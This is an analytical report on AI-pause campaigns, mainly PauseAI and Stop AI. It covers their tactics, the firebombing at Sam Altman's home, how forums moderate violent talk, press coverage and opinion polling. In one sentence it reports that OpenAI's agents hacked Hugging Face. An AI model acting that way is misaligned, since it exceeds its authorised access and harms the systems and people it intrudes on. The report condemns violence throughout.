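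An unknown movement might still gain more from attention than a famous one. Most people in Britain had an opinion about climate change long before Just Stop Oil existed, while many people have barely thought about losing control of AI. A blockade could introduce them to the problem, and a few might look for a group to join. This is the best argument for Stop AI's approach, but it only works if people hear about the protest. The group got far more attention from the subpoena, which an investigator served lawfully, than from the press conference that opened its trial.

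Similar names make matters worse for PauseAI. It is easy to confuse with Stop AI and Stop the AI Race, and a moderate group can't benefit from a contrast that people don't notice. Many people may also not distinguish a peaceful blockade from the Molotov cocktail that someone threw at Altman's home in April 2026.

None of the three studies tested hunger strikes. Feinberg and colleagues' participants disliked tactics that harmed or inconvenienced other people, and a fast does neither. Observers might therefore find a hunger striker more sympathetic than someone who blocks a road, though some would think the striker was unstable rather than take the warning seriously.

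### Why the two groups disagree

PauseAI forbids civil disobedience to protect its credibility with politicians. Its chapters also depend on small contributions from many volunteers, so it has more to lose from arrests than Stop AI, which relies on a few people who each do a lot.

Stop AI's members think there is too little time for PauseAI's plan to build chapters, train organisers and win over politicians. In November 2025, Kaufmyn said that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, and someone who shares that forecast could reasonably reach the same conclusion about PauseAI's plan. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to take non-violent action against an immediate threat, the same argument that later failed in court.

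But a short deadline is a reason to choose whatever works fastest, and Stop AI has little evidence that civil disobedience does. Its blockades in 2024 and 2025 didn't stop OpenAI's work or start a mass movement, and the group still drew only about 20 people to the start and end of Kaufmyn's trial. A stay-away order can also keep an experienced organiser from the place where she most wants to protest. PauseAI has no proof that its approach will be quick enough either, but its volunteers can try something else without waiting for a court date.

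PauseAI has a reason to distance itself publicly from Stop AI without wanting it to disappear. If Simpson and colleagues' results apply here, moderates benefit when people can distinguish them from radicals. Both groups belonged to the coalition behind the San Francisco march in July 2026. Their joint participation probably enlarged the crowd but made it harder for onlookers to tell them apart.

The difference may be shrinking. Stop AI had begun demonstrating outside City Hall even before the court barred Kaufmyn from OpenAI's offices, because she and her fellow organisers had decided that it was up to legislators to stop the companies. She hopes to win over the city's Board of Supervisors, starting with its president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she knows from her years as a labour organiser at City College.

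## Keeping a movement non-violent

PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about breaking the law, but both forbid violence. But a campaign that warns everyone may soon die, and lets anyone join its online forum, has to expect a few people to draw violent conclusions. Between late 2025 and April 2026, each group had to answer for someone accused of doing so.

### The Kirchner and Altman cases

In late 2025 Stop AI's co-founder Sam Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of its leaders, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. Stop AI expelled Kirchner. When he disappeared days later, the group feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers told police he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and "murder people". OpenAI told staff at its headquarters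 to shelter in place, but no attack took place. No court has tested these allegations.

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Security guards put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears*, 2026).

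San Francisco's District Attorney charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other crimes, and called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life" (Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026)). He pleaded not guilty in May. He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, which legally includes firebombs. His public defender calls the case "a property crime at best" and says he was suffering from acute psychosis. Courthouse News reported that she told the court he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February.

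In June police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The phone call alone is weak evidence of a plot. In July the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of a trial, though his lawyers weren't asking for that yet. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. As of July, no court had ruled on whether he threw the firebomb or meant to kill anyone.

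### What moderators could see

The suspect had written about AI in at least four places. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) describes his posts on PauseAI's Discord and on Substack. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported his exchange with the hosts of a podcast about AI, and Stop AI disclosed what he had asked on its forum.

| Place | What he wrote | Known response |
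|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's public Discord server | 34 messages in about two years, including "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act" | PauseAI's moderators gave him a warning and threatened to ban him if he called for violence |
| Stop AI's public forum | "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" | Stop AI gave him a firm yes, and he stopped posting |
| His Substack | Six long posts in early 2026, one of them holding up a "Warrior" willing to kill for his ideas | None |
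| Exchange with podcast hosts | A remark about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", after the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare | None |

These look alarming together, but there is no sign that any moderator saw them together. On its own, the message on PauseAI's server could easily have come from someone who wanted more people to join a march.

Moderators also face the problem that most members who seem worrying are harmless. Suppose 5,000 people use a forum and one of them will turn violent. If moderators notice something worrying about him and about 1% of the others, they have about 51 suspects, 50 of them harmless. Reporting all 51 to the police would waste officers' time and drive members away.

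A movement that acted only on open threats would miss most attackers. In a 1999 study for the US Secret Service, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or come close to it. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand. PauseAI said that none of the suspect's messages contained "explicit calls to violence". This is a fair defence of its moderators, but the absence of such calls is weak evidence that a person is not dangerous.

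### Rules, warnings and bans

The code of conduct that PauseAI's chapter members sign doesn't cover a stranger who joins a public server. PauseAI US also vets its volunteers, according to Elmore, but this doesn't screen people who never offer to help. PauseAI says the suspect never took part in a campaign or attended an event. Kirchner, by contrast, had helped to found the group whose rules he allegedly broke.

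Telling someone what not to write may not change what they are thinking. After Stop AI answered the suspect's question, its forum stayed free of violent posts, but the group learned nothing more about him. A moderator could instead reply privately, ask what the person means and find out whether they are in distress. Volunteers aren't trained to assess this, so they would need someone more experienced to consult and a rule for when to stop talking and call the police.

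Stop AI's handling of Kirchner suggests where to draw that line. He had allegedly already hit someone, and the fear concerned a particular company, OpenAI. Calling the police on a co-founder must have been hard for people who were facing trial themselves, but it gave OpenAI time to protect its staff. However, expelling him also separated him from colleagues who might have noticed what he did next.

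Before banning someone, groups also need to save that person's messages. After the attack, PauseAI banned the suspect and a moderator began deleting his posts, apparently as a matter of routine. Colleagues stopped the deletions, which could have looked like a cover-up, once they realised that investigators might need the posts. A log of warnings and bans would also help a new moderator recognise someone a colleague had already warned. The log would contain suspicions about many innocent people, so a group should limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

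PauseAI breaks with any group that advocates violence. This rule is easy to apply to a group that does so openly, but Stop AI has always professed non-violence, so PauseAI could join it in the coalition behind the July 2026 march without breaking the rule. Elmore says she had already expelled both of Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. Reporters still asked about the two groups together after the firebombing.

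### What to say in the first hours

The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, condemned the attack the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Stop AI did so too, adding that "to the best of our knowledge" nobody who had ever been associated with the group was involved (Common Dreams, 2026). Four days later, Stop AI disclosed that the suspect had joined its forum. Critics could easily have accused it of hiding the link, even though joining a forum may not amount to being "associated" with a group. It would have been safer to condemn the attack at once and say that the group was still checking its records.

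PauseAI had published a fuller account by 12 April. *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) gave the number of messages, described the warning and admitted that a moderator had begun deleting posts. Several news outlets repeated the figure of 34 messages, which made the suspect's connection look as slight as PauseAI said it was. The figure comes from PauseAI's own records. PauseAI also accused some commentators of exploiting the attack, an accusation that was poorly timed.

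### Does talk of extinction lead to violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thinks campaigners share responsibility even when they never call for violence. She argues that people who keep insisting extinction is imminent shouldn't be surprised when someone takes extreme action, and that young, anxious followers looking for a purpose are especially at risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures went further and accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Altman first linked the attack to a critical magazine profile he called "incendiary", then withdrew the word.

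PauseAI argues that frightened people will look for a way to act, and that without peaceful movements they would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise wants to give people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, partly agrees. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warns that ignoring their concerns can breed resentment. He points out that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody had listened to them.

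The two cases don't settle the argument. Both men had heard the warnings, but so had thousands of people who harmed nobody. Both also had peaceful outlets. The suspect in the Altman case had been on PauseAI's server for two years, and Kirchner was a full-time activist surrounded by people committed to non-violence. If the allegations are true, an outlet was not enough for either man. The Altman suspect's mental health makes his case harder to interpret, because nobody can know whether he would have fixated on another fear if he had never heard the warnings.

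Broader research gives each side some support. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe reported experiments in which mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. This fits Weiss-Blatt's concern about a vulnerable minority. But Kalmoe measured attitudes rather than attacks, and a warning about extinction needn't use violent language.

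The best evidence for the campaigners' view that legal protest helps prevent violence comes from Jacob Aasland Ravndal's 2018 comparison of right-wing violence in 18 Western European countries. One combination of conditions associated with more violence was high immigration, weak electoral support for anti-immigration parties and strong public repression of the radical right. This is consistent with the idea that people turn to violence when they can't press their cause legally. But the study covers few countries and a movement with very different aims, so it can't show that a PauseAI chapter prevents attacks.

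Campaigners can reduce the risk that Weiss-Blatt describes without hiding what they believe. They can admit that forecasts of extinction are uncertain, and offer people something useful to do that week. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* combines its warning with a claim that a pause is "entirely achievable". It also calls violence morally wrong, whether or not it would work. The moral claim matters because someone who hears only that violence is bad strategy might decide their own attack would be the exception.

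Industry figures also cannot easily blame campaigners for warning that AI could be catastrophic, because some of them have given the same warning. Altman once said that if people get AI wrong, it could be "lights out for all of us".

### What violence does to a cause

*Agenda Seeding* (2020), by the political scientist Omar Wasow, examines how violence affects a movement's public support, using Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. After non-violent protests, news coverage and speeches in Congress focused more on civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, the focus shifted to crime and riots. In counties close to non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

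Wasow then estimated how the riots that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968 affected that November's presidential vote. Places with and without riots differed in many other ways, so he used rainfall to isolate the riots' effect. Rain keeps people indoors, so wetter places had fewer riots for reasons unrelated to politics. By comparing votes in wetter and drier places, he estimated that violent protest moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency.

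The range is wide, and the method works only if rain in April affected November votes only through the riots. The finding may also not hold for all violent protests. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that support for public school spending rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot.

Wasow also studied mass unrest, whereas the AI cases involve one accused attacker and one missing man. A single firebomb is unlikely to swing an election. His finding about how the news frames protest is easier to apply. The firebombing happened while Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed, reporters were asking her about the suspect. Wasow's results are less encouraging for PauseAI's own marches, since non-violent protest had its greatest effect when the authorities responded with force, which London's police have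 had no reason to do.

### How companies watch for threats

After the firebombing, OpenAI thanked the police and said that democracy needs "a robust debating of ideas" but has no place for violence. Anthropic's security work has drawn more criticism. On 9 September 2026, Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that the company was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development.

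His main evidence is a job advertisement and a podcast interview from 2025. The advertisement sought an intelligence specialist to investigate "global threats" for Anthropic, and listed activism among them alongside terrorism and crime. In the interview, a security manager said that Samdesk, a company that detects risks for its clients, had warned Anthropic that organisers had moved a protest to an earlier time. Samdesk gave about an hour's warning, and Anthropic took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Another manager said the goal was to make security work "proactive and predictive".

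Anthropic didn't answer Boguslaw's request for comment. In July it had told the *Wall Street Journal* that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to catch escalation early. Several people involved in incidents it reported to police were already on its list.

"Pre-crime" is Boguslaw's own term for this approach. Most companies whose executives receive threats would want to know about a protest on their route. His evidence doesn't show that Anthropic has infiltrated a group or keeps files on peaceful campaigners. But listing activism among threats could lead Anthropic's staff to treat the two alike, and the company hasn't publicly explained how it distinguishes them.

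A report to the San Francisco police shows how hard such threats are to judge. A man told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic reported him but refused to show officers the messages, citing its internal policy. Police didn't arrest him, and he later said he had been joking. The law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, had some sympathy for the company, which could face heavy liability if it didn't report a threat and someone died. He also expected AI companies to report more harmless people as public hostility grows.

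A group that already tells the police when and where it will march loses little if a company finds out too. It could give the company's security staff a named contact, so that each side can warn the other about a dangerous person. The greater risk is that people stay away for fear of ending up in a company's files. Those most easily put off are probably cautious people with jobs and families to protect, and their presence helps keep a protest calm.

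## Measuring the effect on media coverage

In April 2026 PauseAI US went to Washington to lobby Congress, and reporters asked its director about the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home. A group can get plenty of attention that does little for its message. To judge its coverage, a campaign needs to know:

- whether news outlets reported its event at all
- how prominently they reported it, and to how many people
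- which frame they used, such as extinction, jobs, crime or a fear of technology
- whether they stated the demand correctly
- whether coverage of AI in general changed afterwards, including in articles that never mention the campaign

### What a list of clippings leaves out

PauseAI's press page is mostly a list of headlines. It leaves out protests that nobody reported, so a reader can't work out how often PauseAI gets covered. The headlines also differ on what protesters wanted. After members gathered at OpenAI's San Francisco offices in February 2024, one headline mentioned "military collaboration and AGI concerns", while another described the protesters as "calling for AI boycott". The page includes the boycott article even though PauseAI's main demand is a pause.

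PauseAI's own lists of media coverage of the London march in February 2026 differ slightly. Da Rui and Fournes write that the BBC and MIT Technology Review covered the march, and that the Wall Street Journal, the Independent, the Guardian and others used pictures of its placards in articles about public worry over AI. *One year of PauseAI UK*, from the British chapter, says that MIT Technology Review, the Independent and the Wall Street Journal covered the march, and doesn't mention the BBC. Its list ends with "and others", so the BBC may well have reported the march, but the only source for this is PauseAI itself. The Independent and the Wall Street Journal may each have published a report, a photograph or both.

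The claim about pictures is plausible, because agencies photograph marches and sell the images to outlets to illustrate AI stories months later. Da Rui and Fournes think each picture helps establish a pause as what worried citizens want, but that depends on the placards it shows. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a first-time marcher estimates that about half the placards were PauseAI's and a third were Pull the Plug's, some of which showed a sad electrical socket and no words. Even PauseAI's included "if you can't steer, don't race", which doesn't mention a pause. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers notice what the placards say.

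Clippings also differ in how much they add, but a list counts a news article, an opinion piece and a photograph equally. TIME's article about the British chapter's open letter to Demis Hassabis established that Google DeepMind hadn't given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. The French chapter's jobs campaign led to an opinion piece in *Le Nouvel Obs*. Opinion pieces let campaigners put their own case, but they are poor evidence of what reporters would have written.

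### How reporters described the marches

A small sample of articles gives some idea of how accurately journalists report the demand. Transformer covered the February march in London, as did the Spectator columnist Evans in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (2026). Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) and exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) covered the San Francisco march in March. Yeni Şafak's report and News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) covered the London march in November. In *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, the local reporter Loubser described PauseAI's mock trial of DeepMind in June 2025.

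| Report | Protest | The protesters | The demand | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loubser | London, June 2025 | Campaigners who warned that everybody could die | A pause on creating AI | Roughly, but too broad |
| Transformer | London, February 2026 | A mix of safety and ethics campaigners, including artists | A pause (PauseAI) and binding citizens' assemblies (Pull the Plug) | Yes |
| Evans | London, February 2026 | "Tired, hungry, miserable activists" | New regulations | No mention of a pause |
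| Tech Newsday | San Francisco, March 2026 | Academics, former AI company employees and campaigners | Companies stop unless all of them agree to pause | No |
| exchange4media | San Francisco, March 2026 | Researchers, academics and safety advocates | A conditional pause | Yes |
| A News | London, November 2026 | Hundreds of people with placards about extinction and AGI | Stricter regulation in the headline, a halt to frontier models in the text | Partly |
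| Yeni Şafak | London, November 2026 | Three people worried about extinction | A pause, and tighter regulation | Yes |

Seven articles are too few to show how often the press reports the demand correctly, but they do show how it can be misreported. Stop the AI Race wants every company head to promise a pause if all the other major labs credibly do the same, wording that Sloan admired for its clarity. Tech Newsday replaced "if" with "unless", which would require a company to pause only when its rivals carried on. It also reported that companies should commit to pausing "if risks become too great", which is a different condition.

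Evans was more hostile, but the demand for regulation he reported came from the campaigners. He quoted the host leading the crowd in "It's not too late to regulate". PauseAI's press release that day asked company heads to support a pause publicly and complained that the British government had passed no new AI law. The legal news service MLex (2026) reported both the pause and the citizens' assemblies, in a summary attached to the campaigners' statement. A journalist who came without reading a statement had to choose among several demands.

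The British chapter thinks that having the demand in its name protects its message from distortion. This worked in A News, where readers of the regulation headline soon learned that a group called Pause AI UK had organised the march. Evans named none of the groups. He called the event a "stop-the-bots demonstration", compared part of the crowd to cavemen howling at an eclipse, and recalled predictions in the 1970s that silicon chips would leave almost everyone idle. This is the Luddite label that da Rui and Fournes watch for. Evans also quoted a chant that if companies "build Big AI, every one of us will die", which told readers what some marchers feared, but he didn't mention that they wanted a pause.

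One first-time marcher planned to judge the march by its media coverage. He supports a pause because he expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but he thought most of the speeches amounted to a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". He would feel better about having gone if journalists wrote mainly about extinction, and would regret adding to the crowd if they wrote about billionaires. In his account of the march, he called a local report "surprisingly positive" and MIT Technology Review's "mixed".

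In November, when PauseAI UK organised a march on its own, all three protesters quoted by Yeni Şafak warned that humanity could lose control or die out. A single organiser may get its message across better than a coalition does. But the reporter chose whom to quote, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in the meantime, which may have made extinction easier for everyone to talk about.

Other news also affected the February coverage. A full-time PauseAI volunteer told the first-time marcher that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the war in Iran had "diluted coverage some". But the dispute also got the march mentioned in at least one article, Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, which reported on a later protest against OpenAI's work for the Pentagon. The article brought the march more readers, but as part of a story about military AI. Transformer reported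 hearing only one early speaker at the march connect it with the dispute.

### Strikes, trials and the firebombing

Nobody seems to have published a count of the articles about each kind of protest. Judging by the range of outlets, the firebombing drew far more attention than any march. Television stations, financial journalists and court reporters followed the case for months. Most of their headlines were about the charges and the police search. The Decoder's headline mentioned extinction, but as the suspect's likely motive. This fits Wasow's finding that violence by protesters turned coverage of civil rights towards crime.

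Journalists may also use the word "violence" more broadly than campaigners do. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) mention activists who threw balloons filled with acid at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and others who vandalised an AI research institute in Montréal. They note that the media sometimes describe such property damage as physical violence. This could hurt peaceful groups if readers don't distinguish them from the vandals.

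Wynd Kaufmyn's jailing drew more coverage than the opening of her trial. But Gazetteer SF's headline about her sentence mentioned the politician she hoped to win over and not the ban she wanted, although the name "Stop AI" gives readers a fair idea of her aim. When Altman was served a subpoena on stage, audiences learned little about why the defendants had blocked OpenAI's door.

The hunger strikes of September 2025 seem to have conveyed the protesters' demands to the media better than arrests did. Particle.news put "Coordinated Pause" in its headline, and Futurism reported what Guido Reichstadter wanted from the head of Anthropic. A journalist covering a hunger strike has to explain what would end it, whereas a reporter can write a complete story about an arrest from the charge sheet.

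These examples don't show that a campaign gets more coverage by breaking the law. Altman is famous, so an attack on his home would have been news whatever the motive. It would be fairer to compare a blockade of OpenAI's offices with a legal protest at the same place in a similarly busy news week.

### What researchers have found

*Images of Protest* (1996), the classic study of which protests reach the news, included protests that nobody covered, which campaigners' press pages leave out. The sociologists John McCarthy, Clark McPhail and Jackie Smith collected police permit records for demonstrations in Washington and searched for each one in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the evening news on three television networks. They found 1,209 demonstrations in 1982 and 1,856 in 1991. These outlets covered about 13% of the demonstrations in 1982 and 7% in 1991.

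The two best predictors of coverage were the size of the crowd and whether the media were already paying attention to the issue. A march of three hundred people is small for a capital city, which counts against PauseAI, but AI has been in the news constantly since 2023, which helps it. The study also predates online outlets, which have room for many more stories than a television bulletin. PauseAI could repeat the study with little work because it already keeps a list of its protests. A researcher could search a fixed set of outlets for each protest and publish the share of protests covered, including those without coverage in the total.

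In *From Protest to Agenda Building* (2001), Smith, McCarthy and two colleagues examined how the media described the Washington protests they covered. They concluded that reports often focused on the event rather than the underlying issue, in ways that could undermine the protesters' aims. Evans's column, which mentions blocked buses and plates of steamed rice, is a good example.

Research on AI news has mostly looked at coverage of AI as a whole. The closest study to a before-and-after comparison for the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 is by Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) analysed 5,846 English-language articles from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Media attention to AI rose tenfold, and articles linked AI more closely with dangers and risks.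 The letter came out four months after the launch, so it may have contributed to these changes. But GPT-4 came out in the same month as the letter, and a comparison centred on ChatGPT's launch can't separate their effects.

In *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT* (2023), Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins examined 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and found that warnings of impending danger were the most common theme. These included dangers much more ordinary than extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos compared news from 27 countries. Existential risk ranked fifth of their six categories, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. This ranking doesn't show whether existential risk would have received even less coverage without the campaigns.

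No published study seems to have measured how the press covers AI protests, or how often articles about AI mention a pause. Luccioni and LaCroix write about a related subject, but their argument is philosophical. Like some critics of the 2023 letter, they think warnings about extinction make companies' products look more powerful, especially when protesters treat "AI" as a single dangerous thing. On this view, more headlines about extinction would be a failure. A content analysis could test part of the claim by recording whether articles about protests name a particular system and the company responsible for it, or just refer to "AI".

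### A study that would answer the question

PauseAI's British chapter has described success as its volunteers contacting every major British newspaper after a serious AI incident, so that each major article about the incident mentions a global pause agreement. PauseAI has built a first version of a rapid-response system, and by mid-2026 had used it once, when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos. Volunteers found the message useful for explaining the news to people they knew. PauseAI didn't report whether any journalist used it.

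A researcher could measure the effect of a march on coverage as follows:

1. **Collect articles about AI in general.** The researcher chooses a fixed set of British outlets and takes every article about AI from the month before the march and the month after.
2. **Calculate the share that mention a pause.** A keyword search isn't enough, because "pause" also appears when a company suspends a product. Two people should read a sample independently, to check that they agree on what counts.
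3. **Set aside reports of the march itself.** Otherwise a burst of event coverage would look like a change in how journalists write about AI.
4. **Record the frame and the demand.** For each article that mentions a pause, the readers note who proposes it, why, and whether the article describes it correctly.
5. **Repeat the count abroad.** Canadian outlets, for example, report the same company news but have less reason to cover a march in London. If the share rises equally in both countries, the march probably wasn't the cause.

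Suppose the British share rose from 2% to 3% while the Canadian share rose from 2% to 2.6%. Company news would explain about 0.6 points of the British rise, and the march would explain the other 0.4. To detect an effect that small reliably, the researcher would need about 46,000 articles from each country in each month, which is far more than most outlets publish about AI. If the British share doubled to 4% and the Canadian share stayed at 2%, about 1,900 would be enough. Newspapers often reprint the same agency report, so the real requirements would be higher.

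The study could therefore detect a large effect from one march, but would probably miss a small one. Combining several marches would help, as long as their organisers had set the dates well in advance. PauseAI UK's protest at Downing Street in September 2026 would be a poor choice because it took place only a few days after a researcher's widely reported resignation from Anthropic. Journalists were already writing about extinction that week, so the estimated effect would include coverage that the protest didn't cause.

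## Measuring the effect on public opinion

Press coverage helps a campaign only if it changes what readers think or do. Most Americans already wanted to slow AI down when PauseAI was three months old, so majority support for slowing down in today's polls doesn't prove that the campaigns persuaded anyone.

### Where opinion stood in late 2026

In August 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

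AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% chose "about right", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The 64% is slightly lower than the 2023 figure, but the two polls asked different questions, and someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anybody to slow it down.

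Public First asked about a pause in six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Respondents could say that AI is already good enough, so development should pause to reduce the risks, or that it should continue because of the benefits. Support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51%, and lowest in Germany, at 45%, with the United States, Canada, France and Spain in between, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Between 30% and 40% preferred to continue. It is safer to describe support for a pause as "about half" than as a majority, as Digi24 does, because the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax reported that the highest figure before rounding was 50.8%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points on samples of just over 2,000 per country.

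In France, a survey by CeSIA also found support for slowing AI down, according to one of the group's members. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern after a week of public warnings in September.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to end it.

### How the wording moves the answer

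The clearest evidence on how wording affects answers comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey that offered 1,007 likely American voters several versions of the choice on 10 and 11 June. It asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe. This is close to what PauseAI wants.

The table compares its answers with those from two earlier polls. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults from July and August 2025, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a survey of 1,001 registered voters from December 2025.

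| Pollster | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Verasight | A temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% support, 16% oppose |
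| Fox News | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

Only 21% preferred the ban to mandatory standards, although 82% agreed that companies should prove control before building smarter-than-human AI. At least 61% of voters therefore accepted that condition but didn't prefer a ban. Their answers may be consistent, because the standards included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, and many people may have thought these would give them the same protection with fewer drawbacks. People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when a pollster offers no alternative.

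PauseAI can therefore expect to lose much of its support in any debate where its opponents propose strict safety standards rather than no rules. The 67% from Verasight also needs a caveat when campaigners quote it, because Verasight began its question by telling people that "some experts" had proposed the pause.

People can also want AI to slow down without objecting to it on principle. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

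Polls conflict on which generation worries more about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found the opposite pattern when respondents were asked whether AI was good or bad for society. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 65% of people under 30 said it was bad, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The institute drew its sample from online panels that anyone can join, while Ipsos used its KnowledgePanel, whose members it selects at random. A campaign deciding whom to recruit could draw opposite conclusions from the two polls.

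### How much voters care

People can hold strong opinions about AI and still vote based on other issues. About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll said human control of AI should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most said it of the environment and the economy. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so their answers don't show which goals they would give up for others.

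A better measure of salience is to ask people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, as Gallup regularly does in the United States, because respondents then have to weigh AI against other problems, such as the cost of living. Up to 2025, few mentioned technology of any kind. The events of 2026 may have changed that, but polls that only ask about AI can't measure this.

Questions about candidates have a similar weakness. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that favours regulating AI, cites a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulation, but that doesn't mean they would vote against their party over the issue.

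Extinction also ranks below other worries about AI. In the poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of respondents saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it would cause human extinction. A third is a large share for such an extreme outcome, but a politician who wants to respond to public concern could start with hacking or job losses, which worry more people.

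AI appears to be growing in political importance. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expected it to become a more important political issue. Before the midterm elections in November, 聯合新聞網's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a Taiwanese report on the Washington Post poll, described AI and data centres as prominent issues in several races, including the Senate races in Ohio and Michigan. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% thought Democrats would handle AI better, 21% chose Republicans and 39% trusted neither. This gives campaigners a chance to win support in both parties, if they can keep the issue from becoming partisan.

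### What an experiment would need

A researcher could measure a protest's effect on public opinion by showing a randomly chosen half of a sample a news report about a PauseAI march and the other half an unrelated report. Both groups would then say whether they support a pause. The radical flank experiments on climate and animal rights used a similar method.

The best-known experiments on protest concern other movements. For *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019), Ruud Wouters showed people in Belgium different versions of television news reports on marches by asylum seekers. Viewers reacted more favourably when the marchers were diverse, behaved well and seemed united. This supports PauseAI's efforts to keep its marches orderly, but the experiments recorded only immediate reactions. They can't show whether the effect lasts, or whether it would hold for a subject as unfamiliar as superintelligence.

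An experiment on AI protests would have to be large. Suppose that 50% of people support a pause without seeing the report and 53% support it afterwards. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. The number of people needed in each group is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47] ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,350.

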